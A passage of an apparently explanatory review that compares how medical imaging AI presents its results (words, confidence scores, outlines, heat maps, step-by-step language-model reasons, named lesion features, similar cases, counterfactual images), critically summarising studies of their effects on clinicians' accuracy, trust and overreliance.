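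An error in a nodule's measured diameter becomes a larger percentage error in its volume, because volume grows with the cube of the diameter. If the software overestimates the diameter by 10%, it overestimates the volume by about 33%. If this happens only on the second of two scans, a stable nodule can seem to be growing.

Software can also be consistent but wrong. If it adds 0.5 mm to every nodule, it will put a 5.6 mm nodule over the threshold each time, and repeating the measurement won't reveal the mistake. AI measures breast density, the proportion of the breast that looks white on a mammogram, more consistently than radiologists do, but the two are about equally good at identifying women at risk of cancer. DenseBreast-info, an educational website, notes that a change from "not dense" to "dense" can affect whether a woman is eligible for extra screening. More consistent measurements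 make that eligibility depend less on who reads the mammogram, but they don't necessarily do a better job of selecting the women who need extra screening.

There is little evidence on how severity numbers affect clinicians. In the lung nodule study, half of the radiologists also saw each nodule's diameter, texture, edges and location. Expert radiologists had supplied these details by hand, though the participants believed they came from the AI. The details had no significant effect on how often radiologists changed their assessments. Trust fell in this group, and some radiologists had noticed that nodules with similar measurements received different cancer risks.

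That experiment tested several features together in 20 people, and the caries study tested stages of decay rather than a continuous measurement. Neither shows whether clinicians choose better treatment when AI gives them a size or volume, or whether they allow for error in that measurement when a patient is close to a threshold.

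## Boxes, heat maps, text and scores compared directly

A hospital that buys imaging AI may have to choose between several displays of the same result. Separate studies of boxes and confidence scores use different readers, images and software, so comparing their results doesn't settle the choice. A few experiments have tested different displays on the same task, but most are small, and their results on heat maps conflict.

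### Adding scores and marks to the AI's result

The simplest display worked best in an experiment at a Melbourne hospital. In *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces*, Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023) asked ten radiologists, two of them trainees, to look for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest radiographs. Tissue samples had confirmed nodules on 81 of the radiographs, and CT had confirmed that the other 59 were normal. The radiologists read them without AI and with each of three displays of a commercial AI product's results, with four weeks between readings.

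The radiologists' area under the curve was 0.82 without AI and rose to 0.87 when the display gave the AI's result only in words. It was 0.77 with words and a confidence score, and 0.80 with words, a score and an overlay showing the location. Neither of these differed significantly from reading without AI, yet eight of the ten radiologists preferred the display with all three elements.

Compared with unaided reading, the gain from text and the loss from the display with a score were the same size, but only the gain was significant (p < 0.001, compared with p = 0.46 for the loss). For differences of the same size to give such different p-values, the effect of the display with a score must have varied much more between readers or films. It may have helped some radiologists and misled others. Tang and colleagues compared each display only with no AI, so their tests don't directly establish that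 text is better than text with an overlay.

The radiologists had only 25 seconds per film, which is enough to read a few words but may be too short to interpret a score and compare an overlay with the film underneath. The score and overlay appeared only when the AI reported a finding. On the other films, all three displays showed the same information, so any harm from the extra detail must have started with films that the AI called abnormal.

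Extra detail did not help in breast ultrasound either. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, to classify images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians read ten images without AI, then ten at each of four stages in which they also saw results from a real model that was 81% accurate. The first stage showed only the AI's label. The second added a probability for each class, the third added the tumour's location, and the fourth divided that location into areas of low and high confidence.

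The clinicians shown the label alone were right on about 74% of images, significantly more than without AI. The probabilities made almost no difference. Accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower with the location than with the label alone, and 6.8 points lower at the final stage, where decisions also took about 55% longer. None of the additions changed trust significantly.

A loss of 7 points is less than one image in ten for each clinician. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so tiredness or a harder set of images could have caused the loss. The gain over unaided reading is also uncertain, because with AI the clinicians rated how far they agreed with its label and chose their own diagnosis only if they disagreed. This made the AI's answer the default, so some of the gain may come from the way the researchers asked the question.

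### Confidence levels, trust and mental load

The same experiment also tested confidence scores. According to the abstract of Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, high scores substantially increased trust and led to overreliance. The results in the paper don't support either claim well. When the AI's confidence was 90% or more, trust was 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale than in the stage without scores, but the difference was not significant. Lower scores had a clearer effect, reducing trust by 0.16 points and agreement by 0.19 points, and clinicians took longer to decide.

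The claim about overreliance rests on figures that look mismatched. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 points with high confidence, which was significant (p = 0.020), and by 8.7 points with low confidence, which was not (p = 0.675). Dividing each effect by the z-value that corresponds to its p-value gives its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is:

1.5 ÷ 2.33 ≈ 0.6 points

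8.7 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 21 points

One estimate would then be over 30 times as uncertain as the other, although the two are almost equally uncertain for trust, agreement and time. If the p-values are swapped, both standard errors are about 3.6 points. So either the significant loss occurred with low confidence, which would contradict the claim, or it occurred with high confidence and is much larger than reported. Even a corrected table couldn't prove overreliance, because the analysis doesn't separate images the AI got right from those it got wrong.

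Mental demand did not change significantly as the display became more detailed, but stress rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale when the display first showed the tumour's location. The researchers suggest that the clinicians found this new kind of information harder to interpret and apply. The effect was small and measured in only 28 people, but it occurred at the same stage as the fall in accuracy.

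### Outlines and heat maps from the same software

Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, kept the AI's findings constant and changed only how the software drew them. Five trainee radiologists in Seoul read 249 chest radiographs of emergency patients with acute respiratory symptoms. They read every film three times, at least a month apart, with a different display of a commercial product's results each time:

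- an outline around each abnormality, with the confidence score beside it as a number;
- a heat map over the abnormality, with red for high confidence and blue for low;
- both together.

The trainees' sensitivity was 68.2% with outlines and numbers, 70.3% with heat maps and 71.5% with both. Specificity was about 89% with all three displays. The only significant difference in sensitivity was between the combined display and the outlines with numbers (p = 0.007). With the combined display, trainees identified about 5 more of the 162 abnormal films on average.

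The trainees also found more individual abnormalities with heat maps than with outlines, 66.8% compared with 63.9%. That result is weaker, because its p-value of 0.043 would be above the stricter threshold of about 0.017 that allows for three comparisons. Nobody read the films without AI, so the experiment can't show whether any of the displays was better than reading without AI.

With all three displays, trainees missed many more abnormal films than the AI did. The AI alone found an abnormality on 137 of the 162 abnormal films, while the average trainee found one on 116 even with the best display. Trainees therefore rejected or overlooked at least 21 correct AI results on average, and the choice of display made a difference of only about 5. Their caution also reduced false alarms. The AI raised 26 on the 87 normal films and the trainees only about 9, so the trainees dismissed at least 16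 of the AI's. Overall accuracy was almost the same for the AI alone (77.8%) and for trainees with the combined display (77.0%).

Three of the five trainees liked the combined display best, so preference roughly matched performance here. But they also rated it the most tiring to look at. Hong and colleagues warn that so much information on one image could tire radiologists with many films to read in limited time. The gain of 5 films in 162 might not last through a long shift.

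### A heat map followed by a diagnosis

Heat maps did much worse in an experiment with X-rays of the hand and arm. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*) recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers online in 2021 and gave each three examinations from a set of 21. Participants judged each image first without AI feedback, then again after seeing a Grad-CAM heat map. After the last image in an examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis, "pathology" or "no pathology", with its confidence as a percentage.

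The AI was a real model that had done well in laboratory tests but poorly on hospital images, and it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The table gives participants' average accuracy at each step.

| Examinations | No AI | After the heat map | After the diagnosis and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
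| AI wrong, students only | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| AI wrong, qualified radiographers only | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

The heat map did not improve accuracy even when the AI was right. On examinations that showed an abnormality, it significantly lowered accuracy, from 62.7% to 58.5% in the main results, though other figures in the paper imply a larger fall. Accuracy after seeing the diagnosis was 13.4 points higher than without AI when the AI was right, and 4.8 points lower when it was wrong (9.6 points lower among students).

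Such poor software could still raise average accuracy because, on these figures, its feedback helps overall if it is right on more than about 26% of examinations, and it was right on 57%. For students the threshold is 42%, because they gained about as much from correct advice but lost twice as much from wrong advice.

The diagnosis may not account for all of the gain. By the time it appeared, participants had seen every image in the examination at least twice. The researchers also measured accuracy for each image at the first two steps, but for the whole examination at the last. At those first two steps, a participant who correctly saw nothing on one image would have been marked wrong if the fracture was visible only on the other. About 43% of participants used a phone and only 3% a diagnostic workstation, and these poor viewing conditions may be why unaided accuracy on a yes-or-no question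 was barely better than guessing.

Trust fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 among both students and qualified radiographers, even though average accuracy rose. Some loss of trust is reasonable, since the AI was wrong on 9 of 21 examinations. But it did not protect the students from the AI's errors. They changed their minds after seeing its diagnosis in 32.7% of responses, compared with 19.3% for the radiographers, and lost more accuracy when it was wrong.

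A related experiment shows that a poor heat map can undermine trust in a diagnosis the reader accepts. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024), 12 British radiographers with extra training in writing diagnostic reports each read 18 examinations. The AI's diagnosis matched the group's on 26 of 30 examinations. But on images where the radiographers saw an abnormality, they disagreed completely with the heat map's location 46% of the time and agreed completely only 22% of the time.

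The more readers agreed with a heat map, the more they trusted the AI (a correlation of 0.58, where 1 is perfect). Trust was less strongly correlated with agreement with the diagnosis (0.37). Readers said they would change their minds in only 2 of 216 responses, and trust had no measurable link to whether they would. The reference standard was the group's majority view, so the experiment can't show whether they were right to hold firm. Trust that depends on agreement is a weak safeguard, because it is high when the reader and the AI make the same mistake.

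A heat map may be more useful beside a written explanation. In *Fool Me Once?*, 85 doctors and medical students judged a real AI model's suggestions on 80 chest radiographs, 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in random order. The researchers chose films on which the AI was right 70% of the time. Written explanations alone led to significant overreliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful type of explanation. These participants knew which finding the AI had suggested when they looked at the heat map, unlike the radiographers who viewed images of hands and arms.

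### Why ratings cannot show a benefit

Physicians tend to like explanations that combine formats. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians, including about five medical students and only about four people in radiology, to rate eight ways of explaining a diagnosis, as well as no explanation. The explanations used boxes, heat maps, written reports, chatbots and pairs of these. The researchers assembled the examples from public images and existing methods, so the study did not test one working product.

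The physicians rated a box with a report highest on all four questions, with average scores of 4.2 out of 5 for being understandable, 3.9 for completeness, 3.8 for speeding up diagnosis and 3.9 for use in practice. Heat maps alone scored between 2.0 and 2.7, lower than giving no explanation at all on every question except completeness.

The physicians also saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each display. Across all displays, half of them trusted the incorrect diagnoses. With the top-rated box and report, 32% of the physicians' own diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. These percentages match 21 and 13 answers out of 66, which suggests they cover both the correct and the incorrect AI diagnosis. If so, the error rate when the AI was wrong was probably well above 32%.

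The ratings reflect physicians' experience of reading an explanation, and a neat box with a fluent report is just as easy to read when the diagnosis is wrong. The "speed" score is also an opinion, because nobody timed the physicians with and without each display. To show a benefit, the researchers would have needed to compare the same physicians' diagnoses with and without AI. That comparison was available in Melbourne, where most radiologists preferred a display that had not improved their performance.

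The error rates are no basis for ranking the displays either. Each display had only one false diagnosis, so two displays could differ in error rate simply because their films differed. Some errors were also easier to spot than others. In one published example, the AI's diagnosis is atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), but the report below it describes a small pneumothorax. A physician could notice that contradiction without looking at the X-ray.

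Ratings still help identify displays that clinicians find confusing or would refuse to use. The low scores for heat maps are a reasonable warning of this, especially as half of this group had five years' experience or less and few had used diagnostic AI.

### The formats side by side

The table lists these results. Figures from different experiments are not comparable because the tasks and readers differed. The figures from Tang and colleagues are areas under the curve.

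| Format | Accuracy | Speed | Preference | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's result in words | Tang and colleagues: 0.87, compared with 0.82 without AI | Rezaeian and colleagues: faster than their most detailed display | Tang and colleagues: most radiologists preferred more detail | No separate figures |
| Result with a score | Tang and colleagues: 0.77, no significant change; Rainey and colleagues: 60.6%, compared with 52.2% without AI | Rezaeian and colleagues: slower when confidence was low | No direct comparison | Rainey and colleagues: 4.8 points lower than without AI |
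| Outline or box | Hong and colleagues: 75.2%, with numbers | Wagner and Schlippe: 3.4 out of 5, an opinion | Wagner and Schlippe: above heat maps | Prinster and colleagues: 23.6% accuracy |
| Heat map | Hong and colleagues: 76.5%; Rainey and colleagues: no gain | Wagner and Schlippe: 2.1 out of 5, an opinion | Wagner and Schlippe: below no explanation on three of four questions | Rainey and colleagues: 3.5 points lower than without AI |
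| Written explanation | No figures here | Wagner and Schlippe: 3.1 out of 5, an opinion | Wagner and Schlippe: close to boxes | *Fool Me Once?*: more overreliance |
| Mark with text or a score | Hong and colleagues: 77.0%; Tang and colleagues: 0.80, no significant change; Rezaeian and colleagues: about 7 points below a bare label | Rezaeian and colleagues: up to 55% longer than a bare label | First choice in all three studies that asked | *Fool Me Once?*: less overreliance than with text alone |

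Clinicians most consistently prefer a mark combined with text or a score. This combination's effect on accuracy is the least consistent in the table, from a small gain over outlines to a loss compared with a bare label. The last column matters most for safety but has the least evidence.

### What reviews of explanations found

Larger experiments don't resolve the disagreement. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, most of them on images or video, with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in 5 studies, made no difference in 6 and worsened it in 2.

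The 5 to 2 split is weak evidence that explanations usually help. If explanations were equally likely to help or harm, 7 studies would split at least this unevenly about 45% of the time. The tally also leaves out the size of each effect, so a small experiment that found nothing counts the same as a large one that ruled out any useful benefit.

The review also defines explanation broadly, as anything meant to make the AI clearer or more transparent. It counts Tschandl and colleagues' skin cancer experiment as one of the two in which explanations worsened performance, although one display in that experiment, a probability for each diagnosis, raised accuracy considerably. The count therefore depends on which displays the reviewers compare. The minimum of 30 clinicians excludes the experiments in Melbourne and Seoul and the one on breast ultrasound. Rainey and colleagues published their 2025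 results eight days after the reviewers' search.

Jackson's team found that explanations could increase acceptance of both correct and wrong advice. In three studies, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong. Differences in how often the AI was wrong may therefore partly explain why similar displays work in some studies but not others.

Reviews of trust report equally mixed results. Jackson and colleagues found ten studies of clinicians' attitudes. Explanations raised trust or similar attitudes in four, lowered them in three and had no effect in three. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), an earlier review, covered ten studies up to March 2023. Five reported more trust, three reported no significant effect, and two reported an effect that varied with the explanation.

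Some of that evidence is weak. One of the five positive studies asked 295 physicians whether explanations increased their trust, so it measured self-reported trust. Another of the ten studies involved only two physicians. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in every study.

Lower trust can also be a good result. In 2 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations lowered trust when the AI's advice was wrong. Only 5 of the studies measured attitudes, decisions and performance together, and only 2 took place in real clinical settings.

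### Why the results on heat maps conflict

The term "heat map" covers displays with little in common. In Seoul, the colour showed the software's confidence score for an abnormality it had detected, and areas that scored below 15% had no colour. In the experiment on hand and arm images, shades from black to white showed which parts of the image had influenced the result. That map also appeared on examinations the AI classified as normal, so a participant who saw a bright patch over the wrist could not tell from the map alone whether the AI had found anything there.

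Hong and colleagues compared heat maps with outlines and numbers, while Rainey and colleagues compared them with no AI. The two results don't contradict each other, because a heat map can be slightly better than an outline and still no better than an unmarked image.

The usefulness of a heat map also depends on the task. The trainees in Seoul had to search a whole chest for several kinds of abnormality, and a heat map draws attention to places they might have missed. A finger X-ray has less to search, and a coarse heat map can cover most of the bone without showing where the fracture is.

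Heat maps have done better in screening for diabetic retinopathy, where the signs are often tiny spots scattered across the back of the eye. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2020 review, describes an experiment in which eye doctors graded the disease more accurately with the AI's predictions and heat maps than with predictions alone or without help. The maps came from integrated gradients, which traces influence back to individual pixels and so shows much finer detail than Grad-CAM. But AI assistance made the doctors less accurate on patients without the disease, and at first it slowed them down.

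*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a Spanish screening system whose developers applied a lesson from that experiment. The software creates a heat map only when the AI's result is positive, then marks the map's brightest clusters with circles on the image. This avoids putting suspicious-looking marks on eyes that the AI considers healthy, though healthy eyes that it wrongly flags still get them.

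The readers' experience also differed. The trainees in Seoul had at most three years of specialist training and had room to detect many more findings. Most of the radiologists in Melbourne were fully qualified, and an overlay did not measurably improve their performance. But experience doesn't explain everything. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, AI assistance in general helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two.

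Finally, researchers sometimes test explanations that no software could produce. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 19 studies with simulated AI because real explanation methods have limits that designers need to take into account. A radiologist who draws a mark for an experiment will usually put it in a sensible place, which Grad-CAM often fails to do.

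A hospital considering a product with heat maps should therefore ask what the colour measures and whether any colour appears when the AI has found nothing. If the colour shows confidence in a detected abnormality, the Seoul results are the closest guide. If it shows how much each area influenced the AI's output, the hospital should at least display the AI's diagnosis beside the map and check how often the brightest area lies on the lesion in its own images.

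## Written reasons, similar cases and lesion features as means of checking the AI

How much an explanation helps may depend less on its format than on whether the clinician can use it to check the AI's answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only when it lets people check the answer with less effort than it would take to work it out themselves.

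### When checking is easier than starting again

Their main example is software that reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Given only that answer, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the software also draws the path, the person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall.

How much this helps depends on how many of the AI's mistakes the user catches. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, d the share of its mistakes that the user catches, and h the user's accuracy after setting a wrong answer aside. If the user never rejects a correct answer, their joint accuracy is

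a + (1 − a) × d × h

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and h is 80%. A user who catches every mistake reaches 98% accuracy, one who catches 30% of them reaches 92.4%, and one who catches none stays at the AI's 90%.

The check also has to be quick. If a full reading takes r seconds, a check takes c seconds and the AI's accuracy is a, checking every answer and redoing the wrong ones takes c + (1 − a) × r seconds on average. This is less than r only if c is less than a × r. For a 60-second reading and an AI that is right 90% of the time, a check saves time only if it takes less than 54 seconds.

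Fok and Weld compiled 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. This pattern fits the argument, but the results were already published when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. Only one comparison concerned a medical decision, the treatment of sepsis, and none involved medical images.

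If a box on a wrist X-ray surrounds a dark line that breaks the edge of the bone, a doctor can confirm the fracture at a glance. A box around a faint shadow in the lung helps less, because the doctor still has to do the hard part, which is deciding whether the shadow is a tumour, a scar or two overlapping blood vessels. If software predicts from a normal-looking mammogram that a woman will develop cancer within five years, a doctor can't use a mark on the image to verify the prediction, because the image contains no visible sign to check.

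Even a box around a suspected wrist fracture can only help the doctor confirm a fracture, not rule one out. If the bone inside the box is healthy, the wrist may still be broken elsewhere, so the doctor still has to search the rest of the film.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest radiographs. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% in the group that saw only the AI's result and 83.8% in the group that also saw an explanation. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased films, so specificity must have been about 68% without explanations and 77% with them. The explanations therefore helped radiologists dismiss false alarms, as expected if they made the AI's result easy to check.

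### Step-by-step reasons from a language model

A written reason can give the clinician several statements to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations in a randomised experiment with 101 radiologists in the United States in late 2025. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series, with a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images for each case.

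A control group worked without AI. Three other groups saw real output, including mistakes, from an early-2024 version of GPT-4. One group got a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another got five possible diagnoses, most likely first, each with a short justification. The third got a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought).

| What radiologists saw | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed correct advice | How often they followed wrong advice |
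|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges show how often radiologists followed the advice when its explanation was correct and when it contained errors. Step-by-step reasoning also outperformed a diagnosis alone by 7.2 points, though the data are compatible with a difference of 0.3 to 14.2 points.

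Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to spot the AI's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a diagnosis alone.

More accurate advice may explain much of the advantage. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis. One more correct answer in 20 could add up to 5 points, most of the 7.2-point difference. The reasoning still had an advantage in a model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant advantage when the researchers compared only cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list. The percentages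 imply that this comparison used only eight cases.

The language model alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so none of the formats produced the joint advantage that Fok and Weld look for. The cases also made the reasons unusually easy to check. In the published example, the patient description states what the scans show, so a radiologist could judge the argument without finding anything on the images. In ordinary practice, the main uncertainty is often whether the finding is there at all.

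When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, most radiologists accepted it, even though the correct one was second in three of those seven cases. This is surprising because Fok and Weld's argument seems to favour lists. They imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. A path to one exit doesn't show that it is the nearest, so they expect people to do better if the software draws the shortest path to all three. Similarly, a radiologist with five diagnoses to compare should be better able to notice that the AI has ranked them badly.

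Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so people stop thinking of others. A list did raise accuracy in the skin cancer experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, but there the set was complete, because participants had to choose from the same seven diagnoses that the display showed. A list may therefore work better when the possible answers are fixed than when the diagnosis is open-ended.

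### Whether written reasons reflect the model

A language model generates its reasons the same way as its answer, by producing likely text. The reasons can plausibly justify the answer without describing how the model reached it. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge research that found such explanations unfaithful and of little help in verifying a model's reasoning.

The study's results suggest that radiologists paid limited attention to the quality of the reasons. When the step-by-step diagnosis was correct, they followed it in 90.8% of readings where the explanation was also correct and in 94.0% where the explanation contained errors. They may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves and ignored the errors in the explanation.

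Fok and Weld argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness when someone has to make a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification can still be sound. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* is stricter, arguing that a physician without access to the structure of the model's reasoning can only rely on the output uncritically.

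The two views apply to different decisions. A reason the radiologist can verify is enough to act on one result, but a hospital that wants to know how the software will perform on other patients needs a faithful explanation or thorough testing. For example, a radiologist who finds the pleural line and missing lung markings that the software describes has confirmed a pneumothorax, even if the network actually responded to a chest drain. But in that case the written reason hides a fault that matters for other patients.

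Lago and colleagues recommend that developers test an explanation's consistency, plausibility and fidelity on existing data before paying to study its usefulness with clinicians. This order saves money, but a developer who drops every explanation with low fidelity could discard one that would have helped clinicians check individual results.

### What different explanations exposed in cancer staging

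In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) studied lung cancer staging, a task with several steps. PET-CT combines a CT scan with a map of how strongly tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. Radiologists use it to stage the cancer by the extent of the tumour and its spread to lymph nodes and other organs.

Ten radiologists in Britain each staged three patients. They first gave their own stage, then saw an AI recommendation and then an explanation, and could revise their answer after each. The AI was simulated. A consultant radiologist prepared its recommendations and explanations from real reports, and the researchers altered one recommendation for each participant to create a disagreement.

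| Explanation | What it shows | Errors it can expose | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The areas behind this recommendation | A lesion missed or wrongly identified | 6 of 9 radiologists |
| Feature plot | General patterns the model has learned | A poor general rule, such as relying on distance from the main tumour | 1 of 9 |
| Decision tree | The steps that lead from findings to a stage | A mistake in classifying what was found | 2 of 9 |

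A heat map can show that the AI has overlooked a lymph node, but not that it has assigned the wrong stage to a node it found. The decision tree can show staging mistakes, though it takes more effort to read. Participants wanted to adjust the depth of explanation to the difficulty of the case.

The radiologists also tended to blame the explanation for faults in the AI. The feature plots were the least popular, partly because radiologists found them abstract, but they showed where the simulated model departed from clinical guidelines. A hospital that chooses explanations by popularity could therefore reject one because it exposes errors.

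There is little evidence that any of these explanations improved staging. Only one radiologist changed a stage after seeing an explanation, and the paper doesn't compare accuracy between formats. The participants said they would be more willing to adopt an AI that provided explanations, but all ten are co-authors of the paper. Their usefulness ratings mean little because the researchers tested them against 1, the lowest possible score on a scale from 1 to 5. Even a group that found the explanations barely useful would have produced a statistically significant result.

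### Named features of skin lesions

Dermatologists distinguish melanoma from a harmless mole by looking for particular features, so an AI that names them gives its users something specific to check. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, trained a model on 3,611 images in which 14 dermatologists had marked such features, including thick branched lines and white areas without structure. The model diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features, and its display names and outlines the features it detects.

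The model applies a fixed rule to the features to reach a diagnosis, so this explanation accurately describes the last step of its calculation, but not how the network recognised each feature.

The researchers tested the system on 116 clinicians, who diagnosed images first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its explanation. Average balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnosis. Adding the explanation brought it to 73.2%, but this further increase was not significant. The explanation did, however, raise clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%. When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it in 67.9% of cases with the explanation and 63.0% without it. That difference was not significant either, but the data are compatible with a rise of almost 11 percentage points.

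In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 studies and found that explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and confidence but often added to their mental load. The typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians, too few to measure a small change in accuracy.

The features may not have helped more partly because they are hard to verify. When two clinicians chose features for the same lesion, their choices overlapped by an average of only 0.28, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). The overlap between the clinicians and the AI was almost the same, at 0.27. If experts disagree about whether a feature is present, a clinician who is shown that feature as a reason for the diagnosis is left unsure about the feature instead.

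A later experiment had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions with an improved version of the model. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation. The earlier display had included doubtful features, but this one showed only the feature the model was most confident about, which is quicker to check and more likely to be right.

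The gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant but amounts to less than half a lesion per dermatologist. It may also come from practice, because everyone saw the lesions with the explanation in the second round. In the eye-tracking data, dermatologists examined the display more when they disagreed with the AI, with their eyes stopping at an average of 22.7 places, compared with 16.7 when they agreed. An explanation may therefore get less attention when the clinician and the AI have made the same mistake.

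### Similar cases and altered images

Software can also support a diagnosis by showing past cases whose images resemble the patient's. According to *Evidential Reasoning Advances Interpretable Real-World Disease Screening* (2026), human experts refer to such cases to justify their decisions, but heat maps and text descriptions do not include them. Some models compare each image with a fixed set of typical examples, though the paper notes that this set may not cover the variety of appearances in real screening. Other software searches an archive for the closest matches.

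Similar cases take more work to check than a bounding box. The clinician has to decide whether the images are alike in the respects that matter, and two lesions can share a colour and shape but differ in the detail that separates cancer from a benign growth. The software may also retrieve only cases with the diagnosis it has already chosen, which leaves the clinician no other diagnoses to compare them with. Showing the closest match for each plausible diagnosis would make a wrong choice easier to notice.

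Experiments on whether similar cases improve accuracy have been discouraging so far. Similar images didn't help in Tschandl and colleagues' skin cancer experiment, and in Prinster and colleagues' experiment, physicians given correct advice did worse with a typical example than with a box. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, reports promising signs for explanations based on examples or named concepts, because they resemble the way clinicians compare cases. It also reports that the studies measured success too differently to compare these explanations directly with heat maps.

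Software makes a counterfactual image by altering a radiograph until the AI classifies it differently. If the AI classifies a radiograph as pneumonia, the software might remove a cloudy patch until the AI classifies the image as normal. The difference between the two images suggests what the AI responded to. If the software had to remove a chest drain instead, the radiologist would have good reason to distrust the pneumonia classification.

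This method can introduce errors. Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues warn in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2022) that the software may make irrelevant changes, particularly if the model's predictions are poorly calibrated. Medical experts who used a tool called *MiMICRI* to alter heart scans found that the results helped them reason about the model. However, some of the altered scans were anatomically implausible, and one expert objected that an image was "not what a real person looks like".

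In *GANterfactual*, people without medical expertise saw explanations of an AI that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays. They found counterfactual images more satisfying than two kinds of heat map, and the images also gave them a better understanding of the AI and more trust in it. This is useful for explaining a model to the public. But a counterfactual shows only what would change the AI's answer, so a radiologist still has to judge from the original X-ray whether the patient has pneumonia.

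### Matching the explanation to the decision

If each kind of explanation makes a different thing easy to check, the choice between them should depend on what the clinician has to decide, as Savage, Sulam and colleagues (2026) propose in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Medical Imaging*, a perspective article in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*. The table compares their proposals with the experimental evidence.

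| Decision | Proposed explanation | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look, take a biopsy or operate | Location | Some support for search: boxes helped most with findings that are easy to overlook |
| Whether a value crosses a threshold, or which stage applies | Measurements and named features | Little: details of lung nodules had no significant effect on radiologists' assessments |
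| How to classify an image as a whole, such as judging a child's bone age | Similar cases or counterfactual images | Weak: similar images did not help people classify skin lesions |

The proposal is sensible, and the PET-CT study gives it some support, because heat maps exposed mistakes about lesions and decision trees exposed mistakes about classification. Savage, Sulam and colleagues also give lung cancer staging as an example of a task that may need several explanations together: the location and size of the tumour and lymph nodes, and a description of features such as growth into the lining of the lung.

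But in their article they argue for a framework without testing it. Their strongest evidence is that many heat maps are unreliable, which is a different point. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists who saw heat maps from a sham aneurysm detector, which found almost no aneurysms, performed no worse than those who saw maps from a good model. This suggests that both groups made little use of the maps.

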